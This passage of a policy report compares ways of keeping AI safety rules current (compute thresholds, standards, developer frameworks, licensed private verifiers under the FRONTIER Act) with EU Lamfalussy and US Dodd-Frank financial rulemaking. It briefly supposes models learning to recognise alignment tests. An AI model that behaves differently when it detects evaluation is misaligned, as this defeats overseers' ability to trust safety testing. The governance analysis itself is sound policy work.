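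The compute threshold remains the law's weak point. The Reason Foundation estimates that algorithmic efficiency doubles about every 16 months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP to train when the law passed would need only about an eighth as much four years later, so an equally capable model would fall well below the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only the legislature can make them.

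## The case for placing the detail outside government rules

Some people doubt that either a legislature or an agency can write technical requirements fast enough. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the floor of the US House of Representatives by 17 September. Agencies are quicker, but perhaps not quick enough. The FRONTIER Act would give an official 180 days to write the first minimum requirements for safety frameworks. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 131 days, it will grow about 2.6-fold in that time. An agency could save time by cutting consultation and court review, but those steps are much of the reason for trusting it to write the rules.

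On this view, the law should state a duty or an outcome and leave the methods to documents that people outside government can write and change without a legal procedure. The government would recognise the documents, check that companies follow them, or license others to check. This would also move the work closer to the AI companies, where Schuett and colleagues found most of the expertise.

### Standards and codes of practice

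The EU has long used harmonised standards for products such as toys and machinery, and the AI Act extends them to high-risk uses of AI. After the Commission requests a standard, expert committees draft it, and national standards bodies comment and vote. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and from then on companies that follow the standard are presumed to comply. A company can choose another method, but it must then persuade the regulator that the method is good enough. Meyers (2025), in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, expects much of the industry to follow the standards for this reason.

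The standards bodies can revise a standard without any change to the Act. Meyers adds that some of the Act's own requirements can also become stricter without amendment. For example, a duty to take "appropriate" measures may require more of companies as better measures become practical.

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) criticises reliance on standards bodies, partly because they have mostly not supplied the missing detail. An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, requires a company to adopt a policy, choose objectives such as fairness and assess its impacts, but leaves the company to decide how to measure them. Standards can be much more exact. A 2024 Chinese standard requires developers to keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it should not. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and at most 5 per cent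 of the second. Regulators can easily check numbers like these, but a list of test questions is the kind of detail that goes out of date fastest.

Hadfield and Clark also object that private standards lack public legitimacy. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private body, developed safety standards for steam boilers, which had been exploding on riverboats. Engineers could settle the matter because everyone wanted to prevent explosions. But a standards body that chooses a statistical measure of bias in hiring software is taking a side in a political dispute, and Hadfield and Clark do not think that opening its committees to more people would solve this. Reading the standards can also be expensive. They paid about $2,500 for fourteen on AI, though the EU's Court of Justice has since ruled, in March 2024, that standards which EU law relies on must be free to read.

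Catastrophic risk seems closer to the boiler case than the hiring case, since almost everyone agrees that a model should not help terrorists make a biological weapon. But people who share that aim may still disagree about how small the chance of that help must be and how much useful biology a model should refuse to discuss to reduce it.

Harmonised standards are themselves slow to write, so the AI Act provides for a code of practice for general-purpose models in the meantime. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises those models, organises the drafting. Independent experts write successive drafts, and developers, civil society groups and others comment on them. The AI Office and a board of national representatives then assess the result. A developer that signs the code can use it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears. A developer that does not sign has to demonstrate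 compliance another way.

A code can supply detail that a statute lacks. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) write in *Regulating AI Agents* that the AI Act contains relatively little on malicious use of agents (AI systems that pursue goals with little supervision), while the code requires extensive safeguards against it. They also warn that industry's role in writing standards could weaken the constraints on agents.

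Meyers has the opposite worry. Meyers reads the Act as intending developers and national regulators to draft most of the code, because companies know the cheapest way to reach a goal. The Commission also gave civil society a large say. Industry then called the drafts unrealistic, while other critics thought them so prescriptive that companies would tick boxes and forget the purpose. A code written by industry alone might be cheaper to follow, but the public would have less reason to accept it.

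### The developer's own framework

A legislature can also require each developer to write its own safety rules and then punish it for breaking them, as California's SB 53 does. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that Congress turn SB 53 and similar laws from New York and Illinois into a national statute that would override the state versions.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have to publish a framework explaining how it decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it tests for that risk, and how the results affect whether it releases the model or uses it internally. It would then have to comply with the framework, pay an independent auditor to check its compliance every year, and face penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft statute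 by the policy analyst Dean Ball (2025), is more demanding about what the framework must contain. It would make developers state when they would stop training or deployment and name the executive responsible.

This design has the shortest rule lag. If a developer finds that its models have learned to recognise an alignment test, it can replace the test that week. The FRONTIER Act would require the developer to publish a justification within 30 days of any significant change, but nobody would have to approve the change.

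A company can weaken its framework just as quickly. If a new model is about to cross the capability threshold at which the developer promised stronger security, the developer could raise the threshold, publish its reasons and still pass the audit, because the auditor checks the developer's conduct against the developer's own framework. The law also gives companies a reason to promise little, since a vague commitment is harder to break than a precise one.

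Supporters can reply that publication lets customers, journalists and legislators see when a company weakens its safety framework, which they might not otherwise learn. That may deter a company that cares about its reputation, but it is a weak deterrent if competitors are weakening theirs too. A government can set minimum requirements, as the FRONTIER Act would, but updating them will require the slow procedure that this approach was meant to avoid. The remaining option is for an outsider to judge whether the framework is good enough, as well as whether the company follows it.

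### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose creating an industry of such outsiders. Under their proposal, which first appeared in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars. It licenses private regulators that show their methods achieve those outcomes, and requires each AI company to hire one. The private regulators set requirements, monitor their clients and penalise violations. A company can switch to a competing regulator that does this more cheaply or efficiently. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke a licence.

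For biological weapons, Hadfield and Clark suggest that a government expert group license companies to red-team models, or attack them to find their weaknesses. To get a license, a company would have to provide high confidence that the models it passes do not make it easier for terrorists to produce dangerous toxins. The experts would decide what counts as "high confidence" and could raise that standard as testing improved, without a new rule each time.

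Hadfield and Clark want a market mainly because it would attract money and engineers to inventing better tests. They doubt that governments could do this work even if they hired the engineers, because public bodies are badly suited to risky innovation. They also think the system would avoid the legitimacy problem of private standards, because elected governments would still choose the outcomes.

The obvious weakness is that the private regulators depend on fees from the companies they check. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks similarly paid credit rating agencies to rate securities, and many top-rated securities later failed. Hadfield and Clark blame weak government oversight for this failure and for that of the Boeing 737 MAX, where the US aviation regulator had left much of the safety checking to Boeing. Nobody formally supervised the agencies' ratings, and the aviation regulator had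 far too little money for its task.

They reply that a private regulator would lose its licence, and so its whole business, if the government caught it going easy on clients. Its competitors would have a motive to report it. The government would also have an easier job, because it might supervise five or ten regulators instead of a thousand AI companies.

This reply works better for driverless cars than for frontier AI. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so the government might have as many regulators to watch as developers. Hadfield and Clark accept that two or three companies could not sustain a competitive market for regulators. Outcomes are also harder to measure. A government can count car crashes and compare regulators within a year, but a careless regulator of catastrophic risk may have the same clean record as a careful one until a catastrophe happens. Officials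 would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which requires much of the expertise the market was supposed to provide.

How governments reward private regulators also matters. *Both eyes open* (2023) studied this with a model from evolutionary game theory, in which companies and regulators gradually copy the most successful strategies. If regulators earn a bounty only when they catch unsafe behaviour, companies learn to adjust their conduct to the regulators' efforts, and regulators have little reason to invest in better methods. The paper recommends paying regulators regularly and withholding the money when they miss something they should have caught. The government would then need its own way to find out what they missed.

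*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests protecting independence by making staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off the boards, and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience. It acknowledges that much of the necessary expertise is in the industry, so stricter limits will make it harder to find qualified people.

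### The FRONTIER Act's verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would put a narrower version of this idea into law. Each very large developer (one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years) would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation. The verifier would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards are adequate, so a developer could no longer pass by lowering its own standards. The bill treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

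The verifier would report at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it will correct any faults, and the verifier another seven to say whether that is enough. If a new capability undermined an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have to report this within a week of reaching that conclusion. The verifier could recommend changes but, unlike Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, could not order them. It would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

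Two of the bill's provisions are meant to keep the tests current. A verifier applying for a licence must submit a plan that names its benchmarks and methods and explains how it will ensure they "keep pace" with changes in frontier AI. The government must revoke a verifier's licence if technical change makes its methods obsolete for checking catastrophic risk. The advocacy group Fathom praises the bill for licensing competing verifiers instead of fixing one testing method in the statute.

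This makes the verifiers responsible for updating tests, which they could do much faster than an agency could change a rule. However, the threat of losing a licence works only if officials can recognise an obsolete method, and the bill would let them convene expert panels to help. Officials may also hesitate to revoke licences if there are only two or three verifiers and all rely on the same outdated test, because developers would then have nobody to hire. The system would also start slowly, because existing developers would have a year to hire a verifier after the government licensed the first one with room for clients.

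The developer would still choose the verifier. The bill calls for rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding, makes independence from the AI industry a condition of the licence, and requires Congress's audit office to report every year on how independent the verifiers are in practice. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. OpenAI, one of the companies that would be reviewed, supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

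The bill would also protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except those over wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Hadfield and Clark note that the credit rating agencies also had legal protection for their errors. A practical argument for the immunity is that damages from a catastrophe could exceed the assets of any verifier, so few organisations would take the work without it. A verifier could still lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the fault and recommended a proper remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

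### Covering developers instead of models

All these designs still need a rule for who is covered, and a compute threshold would go out of date however flexible the safety duties were. Ball's draft avoids a compute threshold by covering large developers, as the Carnegie Endowment also recommends. A company must publish a safety framework if it and its affiliates spend at least $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over three years. It would then matter less whether a modified model counted as a new one.

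A law that covers the developer also makes sense if the danger depends on how people use a model. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an AI agent that ran a vending machine fairly well in Anthropic's offices but lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation. They expect laws built around separate models or systems to miss many of the risks that appear only in use. But they point out that several companies may share responsibility for an agent, and a law that covers only the developer leaves out the business that deploys it.

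Ball's threshold would exempt smaller developers, and this gap could widen quickly. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every year, a capability that costs $1 billion to develop today would cost about $125 million in three years, even if chip prices stayed constant. A company could then build an equally dangerous model while spending far less than the threshold.

Supporters of developer-based coverage can answer that the biggest spenders usually reach a new capability first, when the world is least prepared for it. By the time smaller companies catch up, others may have built defences. Ball also relies on ordinary negligence law, which applies to companies of every size. Negligence law is less reassuring in the case of a catastrophe, because a small company could not pay for the damage.

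The FRONTIER Act tries to combine the two approaches. Any developer that trains a model above the compute threshold would have to publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents. Only those that also spend at least $1 billion over three years and have more than $50 million in revenue would need a safety framework, and only the very large ones would need a verifier. This covers some smaller developers, but the law would still apply only to developers that cross the compute threshold. A developer's framework would need to cover only its models above that threshold, so even the richest company could leave out a dangerous model that it had trained efficiently enough to stay below it.

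## How the Lamfalussy system makes financial rules

The EU has made its financial rules through the Lamfalussy system since 2001, and supporters of delegation can cite it as a large working example. The system is named after Alexandre Lamfalussy, the Belgian central banker who chaired the committee that designed it.

### The problem in 2001

In July 2000 the EU's finance ministers asked Lamfalussy's Committee of Wise Men how to improve the regulation of European securities markets, where investors trade shares and bonds. The ministers wanted a single market across the EU's then fifteen member states, but progress was slow. In *Final Report of the Committee of Wise Men*, Lamfalussy, Herkströter and colleagues (2001) blamed this mostly on how the EU made law.

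EU laws took more than two years on average from the Commission's proposal to agreement between the Parliament and the Council, and financial laws took longer. If the law was a directive, member states then needed at least another 18 months to write it into national law. Negotiations over a directive on company takeovers had lasted 12 years and were unfinished. The same procedure applied to every change, "however small or technical".

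The committee thought that EU laws failed to separate lasting principles from day-to-day rules. Governments in the Council also complicated the Commission's proposals by trying to fit fifteen sets of national legislation into one text. About 40 public bodies regulated and supervised the markets and often applied the same law differently.

The committee proposed four levels:

1. At Level 1, the Parliament and the Council adopt a framework law. It makes the political choices and specifies which details the Commission may settle.
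2. At Level 2, the Commission adopts those details as binding rules. In the 2001 design, a committee of national regulators advised it and a committee of senior national officials voted on its proposals.
3. At Level 3, the national regulators agree on non-binding guidance so that they apply the rules in the same way.
4. At Level 4, the Commission enforces the law, if necessary by taking member states to court.

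This would save time because legislators would have less to negotiate and later changes to the detail would not have to go back to them. The committee's time limits for a Level 2 rule came to about ten months, plus drafting time: up to three months to consult on the problem, three to consult on a draft, usually three for the officials' vote, and one for the Parliament to check that the Commission had stayed within its powers.

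To show how the split would work, the committee rewrote a 1982 directive that required listed companies to report on the first six months of each financial year. The new version required a report "on a regular basis" and "within a fixed time limit", which left the interval and the deadline to Level 2. But the interval turned out to be a political question. The Commission's 2003 proposal for quarterly reporting met strong opposition, so the Parliament and the Council required only brief interim statements instead, which they abolished in 2013. Under the committee's version, officials could have decided the interval as a technical detail.

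### Lisbon and the financial crisis

Under the 2001 design, the Parliament could not block a Level 2 rule. The committee considered giving it that right but concluded that the EU treaties did not provide for it. If the Parliament thought that a draft exceeded the Commission's powers, it could pass a resolution. The Commission then had to re-examine the draft but could still adopt it.

A 2006 reform gave the Parliament a limited veto, and the Lisbon Treaty, in force since December 2009, gave it a broader one. The treaty divided secondary rules into delegated acts, where the broader veto applies, and implementing acts, where the Parliament has no veto. *Commission letter on de-prioritisation of financial services level 2*, an article by the law firm CMS, lists a rule that would set the layout and fonts of the summary that companies give investors when they sell securities. That rule would be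 an implementing act, while a rule that limits how finely exchanges may divide share prices is a delegated act.

The 2008 financial crisis led to the other main change. National supervisors had coordinated poorly as banks failed across borders, and the committees of national regulators could advise and agree on guidance but had no legal powers. In January 2011 the EU replaced the committees with three European Supervisory Authorities, for banking, insurance and securities. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2010/78/EU* (2010) describes the aim as a "single rule book", for which the authorities would draft technical standards. National supervisors kept most of the daily supervision, and their heads sit on the authorities' boards.

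The authorities have more influence over the detail than the old committees had. Under the regulation that governs the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the Commission may not change ESMA's draft standards without first going back to ESMA (EUR-Lex, 2025). The regulation also lets ESMA temporarily ban a financial product that could seriously harm consumers or markets, without waiting for a rule change. ESMA can do this only in cases that EU law specifies, and it must review the ban at least every six months.

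ESMA's technical standards must not involve "strategic decisions or policy choices". When the details require more political judgement, the framework law usually requires the Commission to write the delegated act itself, with advice from ESMA.

### A rule from mandate to application

EU rules on tick sizes use the first three levels. A tick is the smallest amount by which an order's price can change. If a share has a tick of one cent, a buyer can bid €15.00 or €15.01 but nothing in between. If ticks are too small, traders can jump ahead of one another by bidding slightly more, which makes prices less stable. If they are too large, the gap between buying and selling prices cannot narrow, and investors pay more to trade. Exchanges have a reason to keep cutting their ticks because smaller ticks can attract trade from competitors.

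The Level 1 law is MiFID II, a 2014 directive. Its Article 49, reproduced in ESMA's online rulebook, requires exchanges to set ticks that suit how heavily each share trades and the usual gap between its buying and selling prices. The ticks must also balance stable prices against narrower gaps. The article sets no tick sizes itself, but it required ESMA to send draft standards to the Commission by 3 July 2015, about 14 months after the directive's adoption.

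Technical standards of this kind follow a fixed timetable:

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| ESMA consults, analyses costs and benefits, and submits a draft | Until the deadline in the framework law |
| The Commission decides whether to adopt the draft | 3 months |
| ESMA responds if the Commission wants changes | 6 weeks |
| The Parliament or the Council may object | 3 months, plus another 3 if either asks |
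| The rule enters into force and applies | On the dates stated in the rule |

ESMA can skip the consultation and the cost-benefit analysis only if they would be highly disproportionate to the rule's impact or urgency. It consulted on tick sizes from 19 December 2014 to 2 March 2015, according to the memorandum attached to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016). ESMA must also seek advice from a standing group that includes financial firms, consumers and academics. The group declined to advise on tick sizes because the subject was so technical.

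If the Commission wants to change a draft standard, it must send the draft back to ESMA with its reasons. ESMA then has six weeks to revise it. If ESMA refuses or makes different changes, the Commission can adopt its own version or reject the standard. The Parliament and the Council can block an adopted standard but cannot amend it. The standard can take effect sooner if both confirm that they will not object.

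If the Commission accepts a draft and nobody extends the objection period, these steps take up to six months after ESMA submits it. One round of revision and a full extension bring the total to about ten and a half months. If the Commission misses its three-month deadline, it only has to inform the Parliament and the Council. The tick-size rule took much longer than this timetable, and applied from 3 January 2018.

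That rule, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/588* (2017), supplies the numbers that Article 49 leaves out. Its table lists 114 minimum ticks, arranged by a share's price and average number of trades a day. For a share priced at €15, the minimum is 10 cents if it trades fewer than 10 times a day, 1 cent if it trades 1,000 times and 0.2 cents if it trades 9,000 times or more.

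Regulators recalculate the number of trades every year. If a €15 share goes from 1,000 trades a day to 3,000, its minimum tick falls from 1 cent to half a cent without any amendment to the rule. ESMA (2026) published that year's results on 27 February, and they applied from 6 April. Most tick-size updates therefore happen through a formula in the Level 2 rule and take weeks.

The formula needed correcting once it was in use. It counted trades only on EU markets, so a share that traded mostly in New York could look inactive and get too large a tick. In December 2018, as Markets Media's *ESMA* (2018) reported, ESMA proposed letting national regulators adjust the count for such shares. The European Commission's amended rule dates from 9 April 2019, less than four months later. The Parliament and the Council have since added a provision on these shares to Article 49 itself.

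At Level 3, ESMA's *Minimum tick size regime under Article 49 of MiFID II* (2021) explains how the rule applies to trades exempt from the usual duty to display prices in advance. The ticks apply to all orders that traders submit to an exchange, but not to some kinds of trade, such as when the exchange matches a large order halfway between the best buying and selling prices. If those prices are €15.00 and €15.01, the halfway price is €15.005, which a one-cent tick would forbid.

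This explanation is not binding. ESMA can also issue formal guidelines, which carry more weight because firms and national regulators must "make every effort to comply". Each national regulator has two months to confirm whether it will comply. If it won't, it must give reasons, and ESMA publishes the refusal.

### How the design has held up

Early reviewers were fairly positive. *The Lamfalussy process four years on* (2005) found that the EU was preparing securities laws more openly and involving outsiders more, but that it was too early to judge guidance and enforcement.

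Later reviewers have been more critical. Arnal (2025), in *Tackling the twin paradox of EU financial regulation*, a paper for the think tank CEPS, argues that legislators have delegated so much to Levels 2 and 3 that rules have multiplied, but have also put so much detail into Level 1 that the framework laws have become hard to change. According to the European Commission's *De-prioritisation of Level 2 acts in financial services legislation* (2025), the last legislature's financial laws provided for about 430 Level 2 measures. The Commission has postponed 115 of these as non-essential, according to CMS.

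Both faults can appear in the same law. Legislators can veto a finished rule but not amend it, so they have a reason to settle the details they care about in Level 1. They may delegate other details because they cannot agree on them. Arnal traces both faults to the lack of fully centralised supervision. Supervisors in 27 countries can interpret a principle differently, so lawmakers are tempted to write more detailed rules to keep supervision consistent.

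The usual recommendation is to follow the original design more closely. In advice that ESMA (2025) published, its stakeholder group asked for framework laws based more on principles, with more emphasis on supervision. ISDA (2026), a trade association for the derivatives industry, complained that the detail in Levels 1 and 2 had drifted from Lamfalussy's principles. Its members have an interest in simpler rules, but Arnal also recommends principles-based laws.

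The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would refine the Commission's Level 2 powers and give ESMA direct supervision of the most significant cross-border exchanges and of all crypto-asset service providers. The wider package that includes this proposal would also move some requirements from directives into regulations, which apply without national legislation. In 2001, Lamfalussy's committee had recommended using regulations whenever possible.

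### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The system's original purpose was to merge national markets, not to prevent disasters. Lamfalussy and colleagues warned that more efficient markets would not necessarily be more stable, and said that evaluating the risks of closer integration was outside their remit. Even if their system has made financial rules more uniform across Europe, that would be weak evidence that a similar system could keep AI safety rules up to date.

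Financial rulemakers also started with established institutions, whereas the EU's AI Office dates only from 2024. In 2001 national securities regulators already had a European network, which the committee built on. Even so, the committee found that the Commission had very few staff working on financial services and that there were too few experts generally.

The division of labour is harder to copy when the detail is more political. Tick sizes are almost purely technical, and many traders share an interest in orderly markets, whereas an AI safety threshold also determines how much risk the public bears. The AI Act also does not use the financial model for its compute threshold, since no body like ESMA is responsible for drafting the Commission's amendments.

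Finance also has much better data. ESMA bases its yearly calculations on data that trading venues and other firms report to it. After a change in tick sizes, regulators can see within weeks whether the gap between buying and selling prices has narrowed. AI regulators have no comparable record. But even with decades of data, most financial supervisors failed to anticipate the 2008 crisis.

Technical change is also slower in finance than in AI. A share that trades 1,000 times a day presents much the same tick-size problem in 2026 as it did in 2017, although electronic trading has transformed markets since the committee worried about how fast they were changing. If frontier training computation kept growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, it would more than double in the six months that the Level 2 timetable normally allows after a draft is ready, and grow about fourfold in ten and a half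 months.

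## Speed in finance: whether delegated rules arrive sooner

Between 2019 and 2024, the EU took an average of 17 months to pass a law under the ordinary legislative procedure (OLP) if the Parliament and the Council agreed at first reading, and 39 months if they needed a second. These averages come from the European Parliamentary Research Service's *average length of time taken for files under the OLP* (2024). According to the same service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025), 86 per cent of proposals passed at first reading.

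Financial laws take longer. Clifford Chance's *How long is the EU legislative process* (2025) puts their average at 25 months from the Commission's proposal to publication, one month more than in the previous five years. Lamfalussy's committee complained in 2001 that EU laws took more than two years, so moving detail to Level 2 does not seem to have made framework laws much quicker to pass.

Firms then need time to prepare. In December 2022 the Commission proposed the Listing Act, a package that simplifies the rules for companies that sell securities to the public. The EU published it in November 2024, and its changes to the rules on prospectuses and market abuse apply in stages up to June 2026 (Ruddy, 2025, *Listing Act*), three and a half years after the proposal.

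The averages include times ranging from two months to 51. In April 2020 the Commission proposed to relax some bank capital rules so that banks could keep lending during the pandemic, and the amended law was in force by the end of June.

### First rules under new laws

To beat this baseline, a Level 2 rule would have to reach firms in well under two years. Three prominent sets of rules did not:

| Framework law | From proposal to framework law | From framework law to adoption of the detail | Detail applied from |
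|---|---|---|---|
| MiFID (2004) | 17 months | 28 months | November 2007 |
| MiFID II (2014), tick sizes | 31 months | 26 months | January 2018 |
| Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation (2019) | 18 months | 28 months | January 2023 |

MiFID, the Markets in Financial Instruments Directive, was an early test of the Lamfalussy system. It set duties for exchanges and investment firms, such as getting clients the best available result when trading for them. Member states had until April 2006 to write it into national law, but the Commission did not adopt the main Level 2 rules until that August. The Parliament and the Council had to pass another directive to delay the start to November 2007.

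Much the same happened with its successor, MiFID II, which was due to apply from January 2017. ESMA submitted most of its draft standards in September 2015, nearly three months late, and the Commission was still working through them the following spring. Firms and supervisors could not finish their computer systems without the final standards, and ESMA had to build a system to collect data from about 300 trading venues on some 15 million financial instruments. In February 2016 the Commission proposed a one-year postponement. Legislators passed it in June, amending a framework law in about four and a half months while the Level 2 rules that had made the amendment necessary were still unfinished. They could act quickly partly because they were changing little more than a date and almost everyone wanted the change.

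The Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation requires fund managers and other financial firms to tell investors about the environmental and social effects of their investments. The duties began in March 2021, but the standards that specify what to disclose, and in what form, applied only from January 2023, after the Commission had postponed them twice. Some firms also had to report the harm their investments cause. CMS's *What are the reasons for the delay?* points out that these reports were due by 30 June 2023 and had to cover all of 2022, so the standards effectively applied retrospectively. Firms had to collect data for months before they knew exactly which data they would need.

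These cases are well known partly because the rules were late, so they may be worse than average. They also don't show that legislators would have been quicker. If the Parliament and the Council had tried to set 114 tick sizes themselves, MiFID II would probably have taken even longer than 31 months. But the cases are evidence against the hope that a legislature can pass principles quickly and have usable rules soon afterwards. The three took between four and a half and just over six years from the Commission's first proposal to the day the detailed rules applied.

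### Revising rules that already exist

An AI regulator would go through that long start only once. Keeping a rule current depends on how quickly the regulator can revise it, and the record of revisions in finance is more mixed.

The correction to the tick-size formula, which had ignored trading outside the EU, is one of the better examples. The amended rule came less than four months after ESMA proposed it. But the original rule had applied since January 2018, so the rule lag was about 15 months. ESMA spent most of that time noticing the problem, consulting on it and preparing a solution. The amendment was also small, and few people had reason to oppose it.

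A broader revision, to standardise the order and format of prospectuses (the documents that companies publish when they sell securities), took much longer. According to Ruddy, the Commission asked ESMA for advice in June 2024, received it a year later and published a draft in December 2025. The law required adoption by 5 June 2026, two years after the request. Two years is close to the average for a whole framework law, but the comparison is a little unfair to Level 2 because that average excludes the Commission's work before it makes a proposal.

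The Commission has also used delegated acts to slow rules down. The Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, a set of international standards, determines how much capital banks need to cover possible losses from trading. EU legislators empowered the Commission to postpone these requirements, and in 2024 it moved their start to January 2026. Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission proposes to postpone by one additional year the market risk prudential* (2025) reports that the Commission then moved the date to January 2027 because other major jurisdictions were running late. A&O Shearman's *EC adopts Delegated Regulation* notes that this second delegated act also reflected concern about the effect on EU banks.

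This procedure was more efficient than the MiFID II postponement because it didn't require a new law. But it shows that a power to update rules quickly helps anyone who wants a change, including those who want weaker or later protection. An AI regulator with the same power could just as easily postpone a testing duty on the grounds that other countries had not adopted one.

### The 115 postponed mandates

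In October 2025 the Commission announced that it would postpone the 115 Level 2 rules it considered non-essential until at least 1 October 2027. They made up more than a quarter of the roughly 430 mandates for Level 2 rules in the last legislature's financial laws.

The European Commission said it de-prioritised the 115 Level 2 acts mainly because so many rules make compliance costly and complicated for firms, and because the Parliament and the Council need a lot of staff time to scrutinise them. In its letter, quoted in Hogan Lovells' *European Commission de-prioritises adoption of certain Level 2 acts*, the Commission described the acts as "non-essential for the effective functioning of the Level 1 legislation".

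Some items on the list support that description, such as the rule on the fonts in prospectus summaries. Others would have kept existing rules up to date. Regulation Tomorrow lists eight mandates under MiFID II and its companion regulation, and four of them are reviews of existing standards, including those on how firms report their trades and keep records of orders. The Commission also postponed a system for national regulators to exchange data on orders, which Ruddy explains was meant to help them detect market abuse across borders.

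Revised standards for sustainable finance were also on the list. The three European Supervisory Authorities finished their draft in December 2023, and Hogan Lovells notes that the Commission was expected to adopt it in early 2024. If the Commission keeps to its date, almost four years will have passed since the authorities finished the draft. The Commission had a sensible reason to wait, because it was reconsidering the law behind the standards, and it proposed a replacement in November 2025. In the meantime, firms must keep using the old standards.

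For some mandates, the framework law requires the Commission to act by a certain date. The Commission said it would ask legislators to amend or repeal those requirements when they next revised the laws. A revision takes about two years on average, so the Commission may miss a deadline well before legislators change or remove it.

The decision also drew attention to duties that start before their standards are ready. In March 2026 ISDA asked legislators to coordinate the start dates of framework laws with those of their technical standards, and to expand "no-action" relief, under which supervisors temporarily hold off enforcing a rule. Both would help firms that can't yet tell what compliance requires. But if a duty in a safety law starts only when its standards are ready, the rulemaker can postpone the duty by not finishing the standards.

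### Britain after Brexit

Britain is moving much of its inherited EU financial law into rules that its regulators write and can amend without Parliament. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 repeals the EU-derived law in stages. Regulators have so far revised too few of the new rules to allow a proper comparison of speed, but Britain and the EU overhauled their prospectus rules at about the same time.

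The British Treasury began consulting in July 2021, and ministers made the framework regulations in January 2024. The Financial Conduct Authority consulted on the detail in July 2024, published final rules a year later and applied them from January 2026. The European Commission first consulted on its Listing Act in November 2021, and the last changes were due to apply in June 2026. Both reforms took about four and a half years. The Authority's part took 18 months. That is a better guide to how long its next revision might take, because ministers will not need to rebuild the framework first.

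British regulators are still inclined to wait for other countries, even though they no longer follow the EU procedure. In January 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, postponed its version of the international capital standards to January 2027, citing uncertainty about American plans.

### Deadlines in the Dodd-Frank Act

The US Congress tried to force its agencies to be quick. After the financial crisis it passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which contained nearly 400 requirements to write rules, most of them with deadlines. The law firm Davis Polk counted the results in its *Dodd-Frank Three-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2013), *Dodd-Frank Four-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2014) and *Dodd-Frank Progress Report* (2016):

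| Date | Deadlines that had passed | Of these, still without a final rule |
|---|---|---|
| July 2013 | 279 | 172 (62%) |
| July 2014 | 280 | 127 (45%) |
| July 2016 | 271 | 61 (23%) |

The record was worse than these percentages suggest, because a rule finished late no longer counted as missing. Progress then almost stopped. Davis Polk (2017) found that by July 2017 agencies had completed 280 of 390 required rules, only six more than a year earlier, and had not proposed another 80. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) waited until October 2022 to adopt a rule requiring listed companies to recover executives' bonuses that were based on incorrect accounts.

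Some agencies finished their Dodd-Frank rules much faster than others. Fortune's *Four years on, Dodd-Frank is still unfinished* (2014) reports that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission had finished 50 of its 60 rules, the SEC 42 of 95, and the bank regulators 70 of 135. All of them used notice and comment under the same Act, so the basic procedure cannot explain the whole difference. Bank regulators often needed several agencies to agree on a rule, and the SEC had more rules to write than the Commission.

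Politics probably mattered as well. *A Race for the Regs* studied federal rules from 1997 to 2014 and found that agencies finished them faster when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. Statutory deadlines increased the effect. Dodd-Frank's sponsors lost the House of Representatives less than six months after the Act passed, so most of its deadlines fell under divided government. A deadline may still speed up a rule even if the agency misses it, but legislators should not count on agencies to meet it.

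### The dispute over ossification

Many American legal scholars think that rulemaking has "ossified", meaning that courts, presidents and Congress have added so many requirements that agencies struggle to write rules at all. If these scholars are right, an American AI agency would face the same difficulty from the start.

*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) compared the Interior Department's notice-and-comment rules from before and after the mid-1970s, when ossification is supposed to have become serious. The rules dated from 1950 to 1990 and covered subjects such as endangered species, public land and national parks. Agencies did become slower. They completed about 90 per cent of successful proposals within a year in the earlier period but 65 per cent in the later one, when reaching 90 per cent took about two years.

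Yackee and Yackee nevertheless judged the evidence of ossification fairly weak. The department issued over 50 per cent more rules a year in the later period, and the share of proposals that became final rules barely changed, from 89 per cent to 88 per cent. Fewer than one rule in a hundred took five years or more. Agencies also explained themselves better. The average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014, partly because officials started to answer public comments properly.

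Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the study had started measuring too late. Agencies do much of their work before they publish a proposal, because courts may strike down a final rule that differs too much from the proposal. Pierce cited a study of 90 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) air pollution rules, which took four years on average before the proposal and another year and a half after it. Pierce also argued that ossification affects only the hundred or so most economically important rules each year, and that the courts had begun to cause it well before the mid-1970s.

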